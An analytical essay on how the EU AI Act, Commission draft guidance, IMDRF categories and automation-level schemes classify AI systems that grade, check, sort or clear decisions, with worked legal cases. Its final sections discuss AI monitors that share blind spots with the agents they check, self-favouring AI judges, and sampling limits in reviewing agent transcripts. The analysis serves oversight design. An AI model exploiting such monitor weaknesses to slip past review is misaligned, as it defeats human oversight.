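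### Sorting and labelling

Some sorting counts as a narrow procedural task. In one of the European Commission's examples, software sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for, using information already on the form. In another, software scans visa files, turns them into searchable text, puts the documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. Software that spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them may qualify too.

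The visa software would lose the exemption if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", hid some of them, or commented on the applicant's credibility. A score or ranking also usually rules out condition (a). The Commission reasons that such outputs contain a value judgement and affect the assessment more broadly.

The distinction works well for most folders, because whether a document is a passport doesn't depend on what the official is trying to decide. It works less well for the "supporting evidence" folder in the Commission's list, because to put a letter there the software has to classify it as supporting something in the application, which is already a small judgement about the case.

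### Improving finished work

Condition (b) requires that the system improve the result of an activity a person has already completed. The European Commission points out that legislators chose the word "improve" over "review". A system that checks a human decision and offers a substantially different one therefore doesn't qualify. The improvement also shouldn't change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people the result affects.

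Permitted systems include those that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, link each conclusion to the evidence for it, or convert approved text into a more accessible format. Flagging errors is hard to reconcile with leaving everyone's position unchanged. Suppose a student needs 50 points to pass, and the examiner gives her 48 after forgetting to add two points from the last page. Correcting the mistake after a tool flags it changes her result from a fail to a pass.

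Anyone can check the addition without forming an opinion of the student's work, and this is probably the best way to distinguish the tool from a model that suggests 55 for an essay. It isn't enough that the tool only points out the mistake and the examiner changes the grade, because the examiner also sets the grade when a model suggests one. The draft doesn't put the distinction this way, and a final version could usefully do so.

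This condition doesn't exempt a model that checks another model's verdicts. If an AI grader marks the exams and an AI judge then audits the marks, there is no completed human activity to improve. Condition (c) requires a human assessment, so it doesn't exempt the AI judge either.

### Preparing for an assessment

Preparatory work under condition (d) comes before the assessment and structures the material without evaluating it. The European Commission accepts a tool that gives an official handling a benefits claim the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines. These are general reference material, and the official still has to work out how they apply to the claimant.

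A specific recommendation or evaluation of the case isn't preparatory, even if the official is free to ignore it. In a similar example from the European Commission, a hiring system scores applicants' answers in an online assessment and ranks the applicants to determine who gets an interview. None of the four conditions applies, because scoring the answers is a central part of the selection.

The Act's explanatory text lists searching and indexing among preparatory tasks, but search is harder to classify because modern search tools rank documents by estimated relevance. Ian Soboroff's remark that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem applies here, since a tool that shows an official ten documents out of 500 has in effect labelled the other 490 "less useful". A keyword search that returns every match in date order would easily fit the exemption. A language model that picks out the relevant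 passages probably wouldn't, though its provider may well call it a search tool.

### Linked components and profiling

A provider can't avoid the rules by dividing a judgment among several programs. Suppose one model transcribes handwritten exam answers, another compares them with the marking criteria, and a third turns the comparison into a grade. Transcription alone could be a narrow procedural task. But if the components' joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the European Commission assesses them together, and the whole arrangement is high-risk. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a listed purpose.

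A component can stay outside if it is separable and doesn't feed material into the assessment. A transcription tool that only fills the school's archive would qualify. The tool in the example wouldn't, and shouldn't, because a student loses marks if it reads her 7 as a 1.

A system with a listed use that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the filter's four conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as her work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Software that estimates the risk of a shipment from its contents and route doesn't profile anyone, because it evaluates goods. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling either, if nobody draws conclusions about them from it. But the Commission expects many education systems to profile students.

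### Case C: the model that grades an exam

Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes under point 3(b). The European Commission limits this to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and leaves out formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they learn. Intermediate grades count as summative if they contribute to the final result. The draft's education examples come out as follows:

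| System | Status in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grades tests and exams that count towards a final result | High-risk | It proposes grades |
| Gives students feedback in reports that the teacher also uses for grading | High-risk | The feedback affects the final grade |
| Corrects pronunciation for the learner only | Not a listed use | No grade depends on it |
| Adjusts the difficulty of course materials | Not a listed use | It supports learning |
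| Checks a teacher's exam paper for unclear wording | Exempt under (b) | The exam's content and difficulty stay the same |
| Averages existing grades using fixed weights | Exempt under (a) | It only calculates |
| Flags unusual patterns in a teacher's grading | Exempt under (c) | A person investigates each flag |

The exam grader in case C is high-risk whether the school records the grade automatically or a teacher confirms it, because the Commission's high-risk category includes systems that only propose grades.

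None of the filter's conditions applies. Applying marking criteria to an answer requires a value judgement, so the task isn't narrow and procedural. No person has graded the exam yet, which rules out (b) and (c). A proposed grade is a specific evaluation of one student's work, so it is more than preparation.

The classification is less obvious if the examiner enters her own mark before the software shows her the model's 62. A human assessment then already exists, and this order protects her from anchoring on the model's mark. But the model has still made a complete new assessment, and the Commission allows neither a materially different result under (b) nor a new proposed assessment under (c), so this design is probably high-risk too. The order could help the provider show that its oversight measures are adequate, but it doesn't seem to lower the classification.

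The grade calculator produces the number closest to the student's final result, but it is exempt because people have already made all the judgements that go into it. A spreadsheet could do the same job, and a program that only applies a fixed formula may not be an AI system under the Act, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs.

A court may reject the Commission's narrow reading of point 3(b). Annex III, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes evaluations whose outcomes "are used to steer the learning process". Software that tests a student and then gives her easier material roughly fits this description, but the draft excludes adaptive learning systems because they generally don't make final decisions about anyone's education. But a student who spends a year on easier material may still do worse in the exam.

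### Case E: the tool that checks a teacher's grading

The European Commission treats checking a teacher's finished grades for unusual patterns as a listed use because it is close enough to evaluating learning outcomes. However, the Commission exempts the tool in case E under condition (c).

This condition allows a system a larger role than the other three do, since a flag can lead to a changed grade. The Commission sets three limits. The teacher must have finished her assessment. The tool may only compare it with earlier decisions, and may not infer criteria from those decisions and propose new grades. And a person must review the flag by considering everything the teacher took into account as well as the tool's output. The tool should therefore explain the discrepancy, because a flag alone would give the assessor little information.

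An assessor who changes every grade the tool flags isn't doing a proper review. Whether assessors do this will depend on their workload, but the provider has to claim the exemption before it can find out.

In the Commission's example, the tool is supposed to detect that similar work is now getting lower grades. The grades alone can show only a drop. To establish that the work is similar, the tool would have to compare the quality of the students' essays, which is close to grading them.

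The tool also evaluates the teacher. In the draft's recruitment example, a system looks for departures from earlier hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The Commission calls this profiling, so the filter doesn't apply. In a third example, software is used for quality assurance to analyse officials' past decisions on eligibility, and it doesn't evaluate staff performance. This isn't profiling, so the software can be exempt.

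Case E seems closer to the quality assurance software as long as the school uses flags only to recheck grades. If the head teacher counts each teacher's flags for the annual appraisal, the same calculation becomes an evaluation of performance at work. The tool would then lose the exemption and probably also fall under the Act's employment uses. The provider should clearly rule out this use, but even then, a pattern of one teacher's decisions over several years looks a lot like information about that teacher's reliability.

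### When a score is already a decision

The EU's highest court had drawn a different line in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the calculation, but it disclosed its method only in general terms. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

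The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision under EU data protection law if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse consumer loans. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

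The AI Act permits high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. Data protection law instead forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

Another difference is that the Commission's draft starts from the purpose a provider declares before anyone uses the system, while the court looked at what lenders did with the score. Under the court's test, the same score could be an automated decision at one bank and only a contribution to a decision at another, depending on how heavily each bank relies on it. Under the AI Act, scoring people's creditworthiness is a listed use at both banks.

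If examiners confirm the model's grade in nearly every case, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the model's grade is effectively the decision, even though the examiners sign it. Applying that reasoning to examiners goes beyond the ruling, which concerned a score that one company passed to another, and a school's own examiners may not count as a separate recipient. The court also set no threshold for strong reliance.

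A system can do harm even if people follow its advice far less often than any plausible threshold would require. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals ignored much of the model's advice, but the biased model still changed whom they favoured. The AI Act's list covers such a system no matter how often people reject its advice.

### What applies now

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

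If a provider has put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk requirements apply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the unchanged version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A company could therefore launch an exam grader in November 2027 and sell it to private universities for years without meeting the requirements. This exemption would probably end sooner if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, since developers of AI graders are likely to want newer models often.

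The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. Only the quality management standard was out by late October 2026, so providers had no standard to follow for human oversight.

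Guidance for the organisations that use these systems is unfinished too. Certain users of Annex III systems will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

### Too strict or too trusting?

Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the summer's amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. She is criticizing the amending regulation, but if she is right about the burden, the draft guidelines' narrow reading of every exemption makes it worse. A small company whose software ranks scholarship applications for a committee would face the full set of duties even if the committee reads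 every application.

The European Commission says it reads the filter narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also stresses that high-risk status isn't a ban, and that a bad evaluation in education can affect someone's later ability to earn a living. These are good reasons for treating exam graders as high-risk, but they are weaker for a ranking that has little effect on the outcome, because the Act's text ties the exemption to whether a system materially influences decisions.

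The draft handles this tension awkwardly. A provider that meets one condition doesn't need to show separately that its system is low-risk, but it must interpret that condition in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence outcomes. The Commission doesn't ask providers to measure that influence. A test in which some officials work with the tool and others without it would often be feasible and could show that a supposedly preparatory tool changes decisions.

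The opposite objection is that the provider is the first to judge its own system. It must write down what the system is for, why the use is listed, which condition it relies on and why there is no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules.

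They can only do this for systems they decide to look at, and the public will have less to help them choose. The European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty because they consider it crucial for public accountability, but they removed two items from the form, including the short summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk. A teachers' union that looks up a grading checker will still see which condition the provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons.

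## Where the four schemes disagree about the same judgments

When a school has a teacher confirm a model's exam grades, the model moves down the ten-level scale but stays high-risk under the EU AI Act. The table places all six cases in all four schemes to show other such disagreements. Levels follow the 2000 wording. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions because its source text doesn't discuss the case, and "not covered" means the scheme has no category for the case.

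| Case | Level of automation | Human's position | IMDRF | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: choosing a model for release | 4 if the developer weighs the scores, 7 if a script releases the winner* | In the loop for the release if she decides, out of it for each score* | Not covered | Not high-risk* |
| B: approving an agent's actions | 7 or higher, but 5 after repeated blocks* | On the loop while the user watches, otherwise out; in after repeated blocks* | Not covered | Not high-risk, unless the agent does listed work* |
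| C: grading an exam | 4 or 5 if a teacher has the last word, otherwise 7 or higher* | In the loop if she confirms each grade, otherwise on or out* | Not covered | High-risk either way |
| D: clearing normal chest X-rays | 7 or higher for cleared X-rays* | Out of the loop for cleared X-rays, in it for the rest | Category IV*, conditionally autonomous | High-risk, as a class IIb device |
| E: checking a teacher's grading | 1 for the grade, no level for checking it* | No term for the tool's role; the assessor is in the loop for any change* | Not covered | Listed use, but exempt |
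| F: sorting transcripts | 1 for each finding* | In the loop for each finding, out of it for unread transcripts* | Not covered | Not listed for AI agents' transcripts*; no procedural exemption in a listed use |

IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy matches row D of this table, including its description of the output as taking effect "without user in the loop". EU guidance from the same year, which links medical device classes to the AI Act, also agrees with row D. Both regulatory comparisons concern medical software, so they can't confirm the other five rows.

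### Sorting for a reviewer (case F)

The reviewer in case F makes every finding herself, so the decision is at level 1. Labelling the transcripts automates part of the earlier information-gathering stage, but labels that leave everything in view are a low level of automation there too.

The European Commission takes almost the opposite view when the use is on its list, and doesn't accept such labels as a narrow procedural task. A provider could instead argue that the labels meet the condition for preparatory work, since they come before the assessment, but the draft doesn't settle whether this would succeed. Under the draft, indexing and searching count as preparation only if the output's possible effect on the later assessment is very low. That is hard to claim for a label that determines which files a busy reviewer opens.

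Suppose ten of 2,000 transcripts record misconduct. The evaluator labels 300 transcripts "useful", including eight of the ten, and the reviewer has time to read those 300. She can find at most eight, however careful she is. If she also reads a random 50 of the other 1,700, she will almost certainly miss the remaining two. Finding no misconduct in those 50 wouldn't reassure her much, because at 95% confidence up to about 100 of the 1,700 could record it.

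If she had a month instead of a week, she could read all 2,000, and the labels would affect little besides her reading order and expectations. In both situations, the decision is at level 1 and the software has the same legal status. How much the AI evaluator decides depends on the share of the material she opens, which neither scheme takes into account.

The software's legal status depends on whose files it labels. Labelling transcripts of an AI agent's sessions isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but applying the same labels to visa applications would probably make the software high-risk. If an employer used the transcripts to assess the staff who ran the agents, the software could fall under the Act's employment uses.

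### Adding a reviewer (case C)

Suppose a school lets the model in case C record grades by itself, then requires a teacher to approve each one. The grading decision drops from level 7 or higher to level 5, and the teacher is now in the loop. For comparable medical software, IMDRF's degree of autonomy would change from autonomous to non-autonomous, but the model's status under the AI Act stays the same.

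Besides the Commission's argument about purpose, there is a practical reason to keep an AI grader classified as high-risk when a school adds a teacher. If adding the teacher removed that status, it would also remove the duty to have anyone oversee the grader. The school could then remove the teacher, which would make the system high-risk again.

Under the IMDRF scheme, human review can lower a product's category if it is part of the product's normal use, as in the version of ChestLink where radiologists sign every report. The AI Act has no such reduction. Under the Act, review matters only for systems already classed as high-risk, whose oversight measures must suit their level of autonomy.

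Experiments with human reviewers support the EU's approach. Reviewers often follow wrong advice or overturn correct verdicts, so lowering a system's class because it has a reviewer would give credit for a safeguard that nobody has tested. The drawback is that a company whose software only suggests grades has the same legal status as one whose software records grades that no one has reviewed, so companies have less reason to build the more cautious product.

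The school can still use the level of automation to tell who will notice if the grader starts returning nonsense. At level 5, a teacher sees each grade before it counts, while at level 8 the school may learn of the problem only when a parent reports it.

### Clearing X-rays alone (case D)

Case D is the only case that all four schemes cover. It is also the only one subject to two EU laws that set different criteria for accepting a machine's judgment.

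The AI Act applies to medical software through its rules on regulated products. The MDCG, the group of national officials that coordinates EU medical device law, explained the overlap in non-binding joint guidance with the AI Board, a similar group for the AI Act (MDCG, 2025). Device law requires an outside body to assess software in classes IIa, IIb and III, so AI software in those classes is high-risk, while ordinary class I software isn't.

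ChestLink is a class IIb device and therefore high-risk under the AI Act. The MDCG lists devices that hospitals make for their own use, under the in-house rules of device law, as not high-risk. If a hospital could build equivalent software under those rules, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to it, although a missed tumour would be just as dangerous.

The device class determines a product's status under the AI Act, not the other way around. The European Commission applies the Article 6(3) filter only to the listed uses, so medical devices that become high-risk through their class can't use it. A class IIa program that puts scans in order for a radiologist therefore can't claim an exemption by arguing that it only does preparatory work.

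The two laws differ most over evidence. To get a certificate under device law, a manufacturer must support the software's safety and performance with clinical evidence. If the evidence is good enough, the software can report without a radiologist, as ChestLink does. Article 14 requires oversight however accurate the system is, but the measures must be proportionate to the risk, so the provider of a very accurate system could argue for lighter oversight.

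A hospital can probably satisfy both laws, since Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each report. A radiologist could check a sample of cleared X-rays every week, with the power to reopen reports, make the software more cautious or switch it off. But sampling is a weak check on rare errors, and it gets weaker as the software improves. If one cleared X-ray in 1,000 is abnormal, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors about 74% of the time.

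MDCG generally wants people to be able to intervene in critical decisions, but it says highly autonomous surgical software should be designed not to allow intervention in critical parts of an operation where this would put the patient at risk. It treats oversight here as a form of risk management, in which safe design comes before alarms and information for users. This reasoning suits a law about physical safety better than it suits Article 14, under which oversight also protects fundamental rights. MDCG doesn't explain how far the surgical exception extends.

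The two laws also assign roles differently. In device law, a "user" is the healthcare professional or patient who uses the device. In the AI Act, the deployer can be the whole hospital, and MDCG warns against treating the two terms as equivalent. A manufacturer can describe exactly where the radiologist is in the loop without establishing who at the hospital has the authority to switch off the software.

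#### The attempt to move medical devices out

The medical technology industry wanted a single set of rules. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, don't apply directly to products in Section B. The European Parliament voted for the same move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network.

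Medical devices stayed in Section A when negotiators reached a deal on the wider amendments on 7 May. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany while medical devices had not. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery to Section B. The December package is separate legislation. If it passes as the Commission proposed it, Article 14 will no longer apply directly to ChestLink.

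The July law may loosen the requirement even without that move. It lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, for products in Section A if the laws covering those products protect people at least as well and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties affected.

Manufacturers would have some trouble showing that device law already provides equivalent oversight. MDCG says device law supports oversight by requiring safe design and performance but doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI. Still, the oversight X-ray software needs when the product rules start to apply in August 2028 may depend on how the Commission uses this power.

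### A machine that checks a person (case E)

The loop terms describe where a person stands in relation to a machine's decision. In case E, a teacher makes the decision and the machine checks it. One could say the tool is on the teacher's loop, except that it can't intervene. The assessor who investigates a flag is in the loop for any change of grade, but she would also be if a model had assigned the original grade.

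The ten levels don't fit either, because none of them describes a computer that comments on a decision a person has already made. From level 2 up, the computer contributes before a person decides or decides in the person's place.

IMDRF comes closer. It lists "second checks" among the outputs that come late in a patient's care, which would include software that rereads scans after a radiologist has called them normal. It also suggests asking whether software creates a single point of failure. That question distinguishes case E from case D better than the loop terms do. If the grading tool misses an unfair grade, the grade stands, as it would have without the tool. But if ChestLink clears an X-ray that shows a tumour, it has replaced a radiologist who might have seen the tumour.

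The same distinction appears in another of IMDRF's examples, software that relieves pain. Cancer patients use it alongside medication. Arthritis patients who can't take other pain relief use it as their only treatment, and IMDRF considers the risk potentially higher for them, even though the software does the same thing for both groups.

The Commission has good reason to treat case E leniently, because a missed flag leaves students no worse off. A false flag is more dangerous, since it could lead the assessor to change a correct grade.

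Another problem is that the tool compares the teacher with her own past grading, so it can check whether she is consistent but not whether she is fair. If she has always marked one group of students too harshly, the tool won't flag her for doing it again, and may flag her when she starts marking them fairly. A model that graded the essays afresh might detect the unfairness, but the tool would lose its exemption if it proposed new grades.

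### Judging models (cases A and B)

Levels of automation and the loop terms don't depend on whom a decision affects, so they apply easily to evaluators that judge models. IMDRF's categories apply only when there is a patient, and most of the uses listed in the AI Act involve an effect on someone's rights or prospects.

Several of these uses cover only the evaluation of natural persons. For example, the European Commission says software that judges companies' creditworthiness from their financial statements isn't high-risk as long as nobody intends it to evaluate people's personal finances. A model being considered for release isn't a natural person either, so these uses don't cover its evaluation.

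The consequences can still be large. Suppose the evaluator in case A picks the worse model, which gives a harmful answer to one health question in 2,000 rather than one in 3,000. If users ask 30 million such questions a month, the mistake causes 5,000 more harmful answers a month. A wrong exam grade harms one student, but she can't choose another examiner, whereas a developer can withdraw a bad model and users can stop using it. That is a reason to protect her more strictly, but the users who get those 5,000 answers will probably never learn that an evaluator's score led to the model's release.

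Official standards could eventually restrict the use of AI judges in the evaluations that the Act requires for the most capable models. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet asked the standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead refers providers to the voluntary Code of Practice.

The Act covers some machines that judge other machines. The European Commission counts supervising another system's safety function as a safety function in the part of its draft on regulated products. An example is an AI system that monitors a safety component through sensors in real time. The supervising system is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. The draft came out before the July amendments, which changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition still covers components whose purpose is to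 prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so the example probably still applies.

A classifier like the one in case B could therefore be high-risk if its agent controlled pressure equipment, but it isn't high-risk when its agent edits code on a laptop. This distinction makes sense for the risk of explosions, but an agent with access to a company's servers can also do a great deal of damage, and the rules on regulated products don't cover it.

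### One boundary or three?

Three of the schemes have a boundary near the step from informing to recommending. In Parasuraman and colleagues' model, the limits for risky decisions begin where the computer moves from analysing information to selecting a decision. The trade-off was also worse at this step in the pooled operator experiments. IMDRF's boundary is between informing and driving clinical management, and the Commission's is between general input and a specific recommendation or evaluation.

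The loop terms do not distinguish between a person who decides from raw data and a person who approves a machine's choice, because both are "in the loop."

If the other schemes shared one boundary, they would put the same outputs on the same side of it. The next table tests this with four kinds of output that a machine could give someone deciding about a patient, a student or an applicant. "Before" means that the output is on the informing side. The placements apply the schemes' definitions and don't come from the documents.

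| Output | Operator experiments | IMDRF's 2014 categories | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reference material, such as guidelines | Before | Before | Before |
| A score for this person's case | Before, as analysis | Either, depending on its use | After, as a specific evaluation |
| An unranked list of options | After, as a low level of decision automation | Before | Unclear |
| One recommended option | After | After, if it guides the next step in care | After |

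The schemes agree about reference material and mostly agree about a single recommendation, but they disagree about scores, which many AI evaluators return. A developer who wanted a tool to count as informing under all three boundaries would have to remove the score. For example, an exam tool could mark the passages where a student addresses each criterion without indicating how well she does so.

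The boundaries differ because the people who drew them had different concerns. The operator experiments tested how well someone takes over from a failed machine. IMDRF is concerned with how directly an output leads to care, and the Commission with whether the output affects the substance of a decision. For example, a loan officer can remain able to judge an application herself even when a credit score determines, in practice, who gets a loan.

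IMDRF's 2025 document makes a single line even harder to draw because it separates clinical interpretations, such as a diagnosis or the probability of a disease, from workflow recommendations, such as an additional test. An AI evaluator could make a workflow recommendation by suggesting that another examiner read a script, without openly assessing the script. That recommendation isn't about the grade, but under the Commission's draft it might still count as an evaluation if the tool picked scripts by how doubtful their grades looked.

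These therefore seem to be three separate boundaries that lie close together, which limits how much their agreement can prove. Only the boundary in the operator experiments is an empirical finding, and the evidence for it is thin. The regulators' boundaries are definitions, so they can't confirm that finding.

### Shared errors and favoured outcomes

None of the four schemes classifies an evaluator by whether its errors are independent of those of the system it judges. Suppose the agent in case B and the classifier that checks it are built on the same model, and the developer replaces the classifier with one from an unrelated company. The new classifier may catch mistakes that the old one shared with the agent, but the level of automation, the user's position in the loop and the system's legal status all stay the same.

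The effect can be large. Let $p$ be the probability that the system makes an error, $q$ the probability that the evaluator's verdict is wrong, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two kinds of error. The probability that both are wrong on the same task is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

If a model and its evaluator are each wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both will be wrong on 4.6%. In 10,000 tasks, the evaluator would then miss about 460 errors instead of 100, even though its accuracy is the same. Studies have found strongly correlated errors even between language models from different companies, so choosing an evaluator from another company isn't enough to establish that its errors are independent.

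The existing rules on independence, in Article 14 and the EU's Code of Practice, are about people and organisations, but two companies with no financial ties can still sell models that make the same mistakes.

IMDRF's question about a single point of failure could be extended to models more easily. In its prediabetes example, IMDRF treats routine care as a backup for the software. If the backup were instead a second AI model that tended to miss the same patients, the arrangement would still have something close to a single point of failure.

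The schemes also don't classify evaluators by whether they might favour a particular outcome. In case A, a developer could use an evaluator built on the same model as one of the two candidates without changing any entry in the first table. This could bias the comparison, since researchers have found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

Favouritism is especially harmful in benchmark averages because, unlike random errors, it doesn't average out. Suppose two candidate models each answer 70% of 5,000 questions correctly, and the evaluator adds three percentage points to the score of the one it resembles. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such averages by about 0.9 points, so the favoured model would score higher almost every time. More questions would make this even more certain.

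Developers can test whether an evaluator shares the judged system's blind spots by mixing errors the system made with equally serious errors from other sources, then counting how many of each the evaluator catches. If it catches 95 of 100 errors from other sources but only 70 of 100 of the system's own, it probably shares some of the system's blind spots, provided both sets are equally hard to detect. Developers would need human reviewers or questions with known answers to collect the system's own errors, because the evaluator can't identify the errors it misses.
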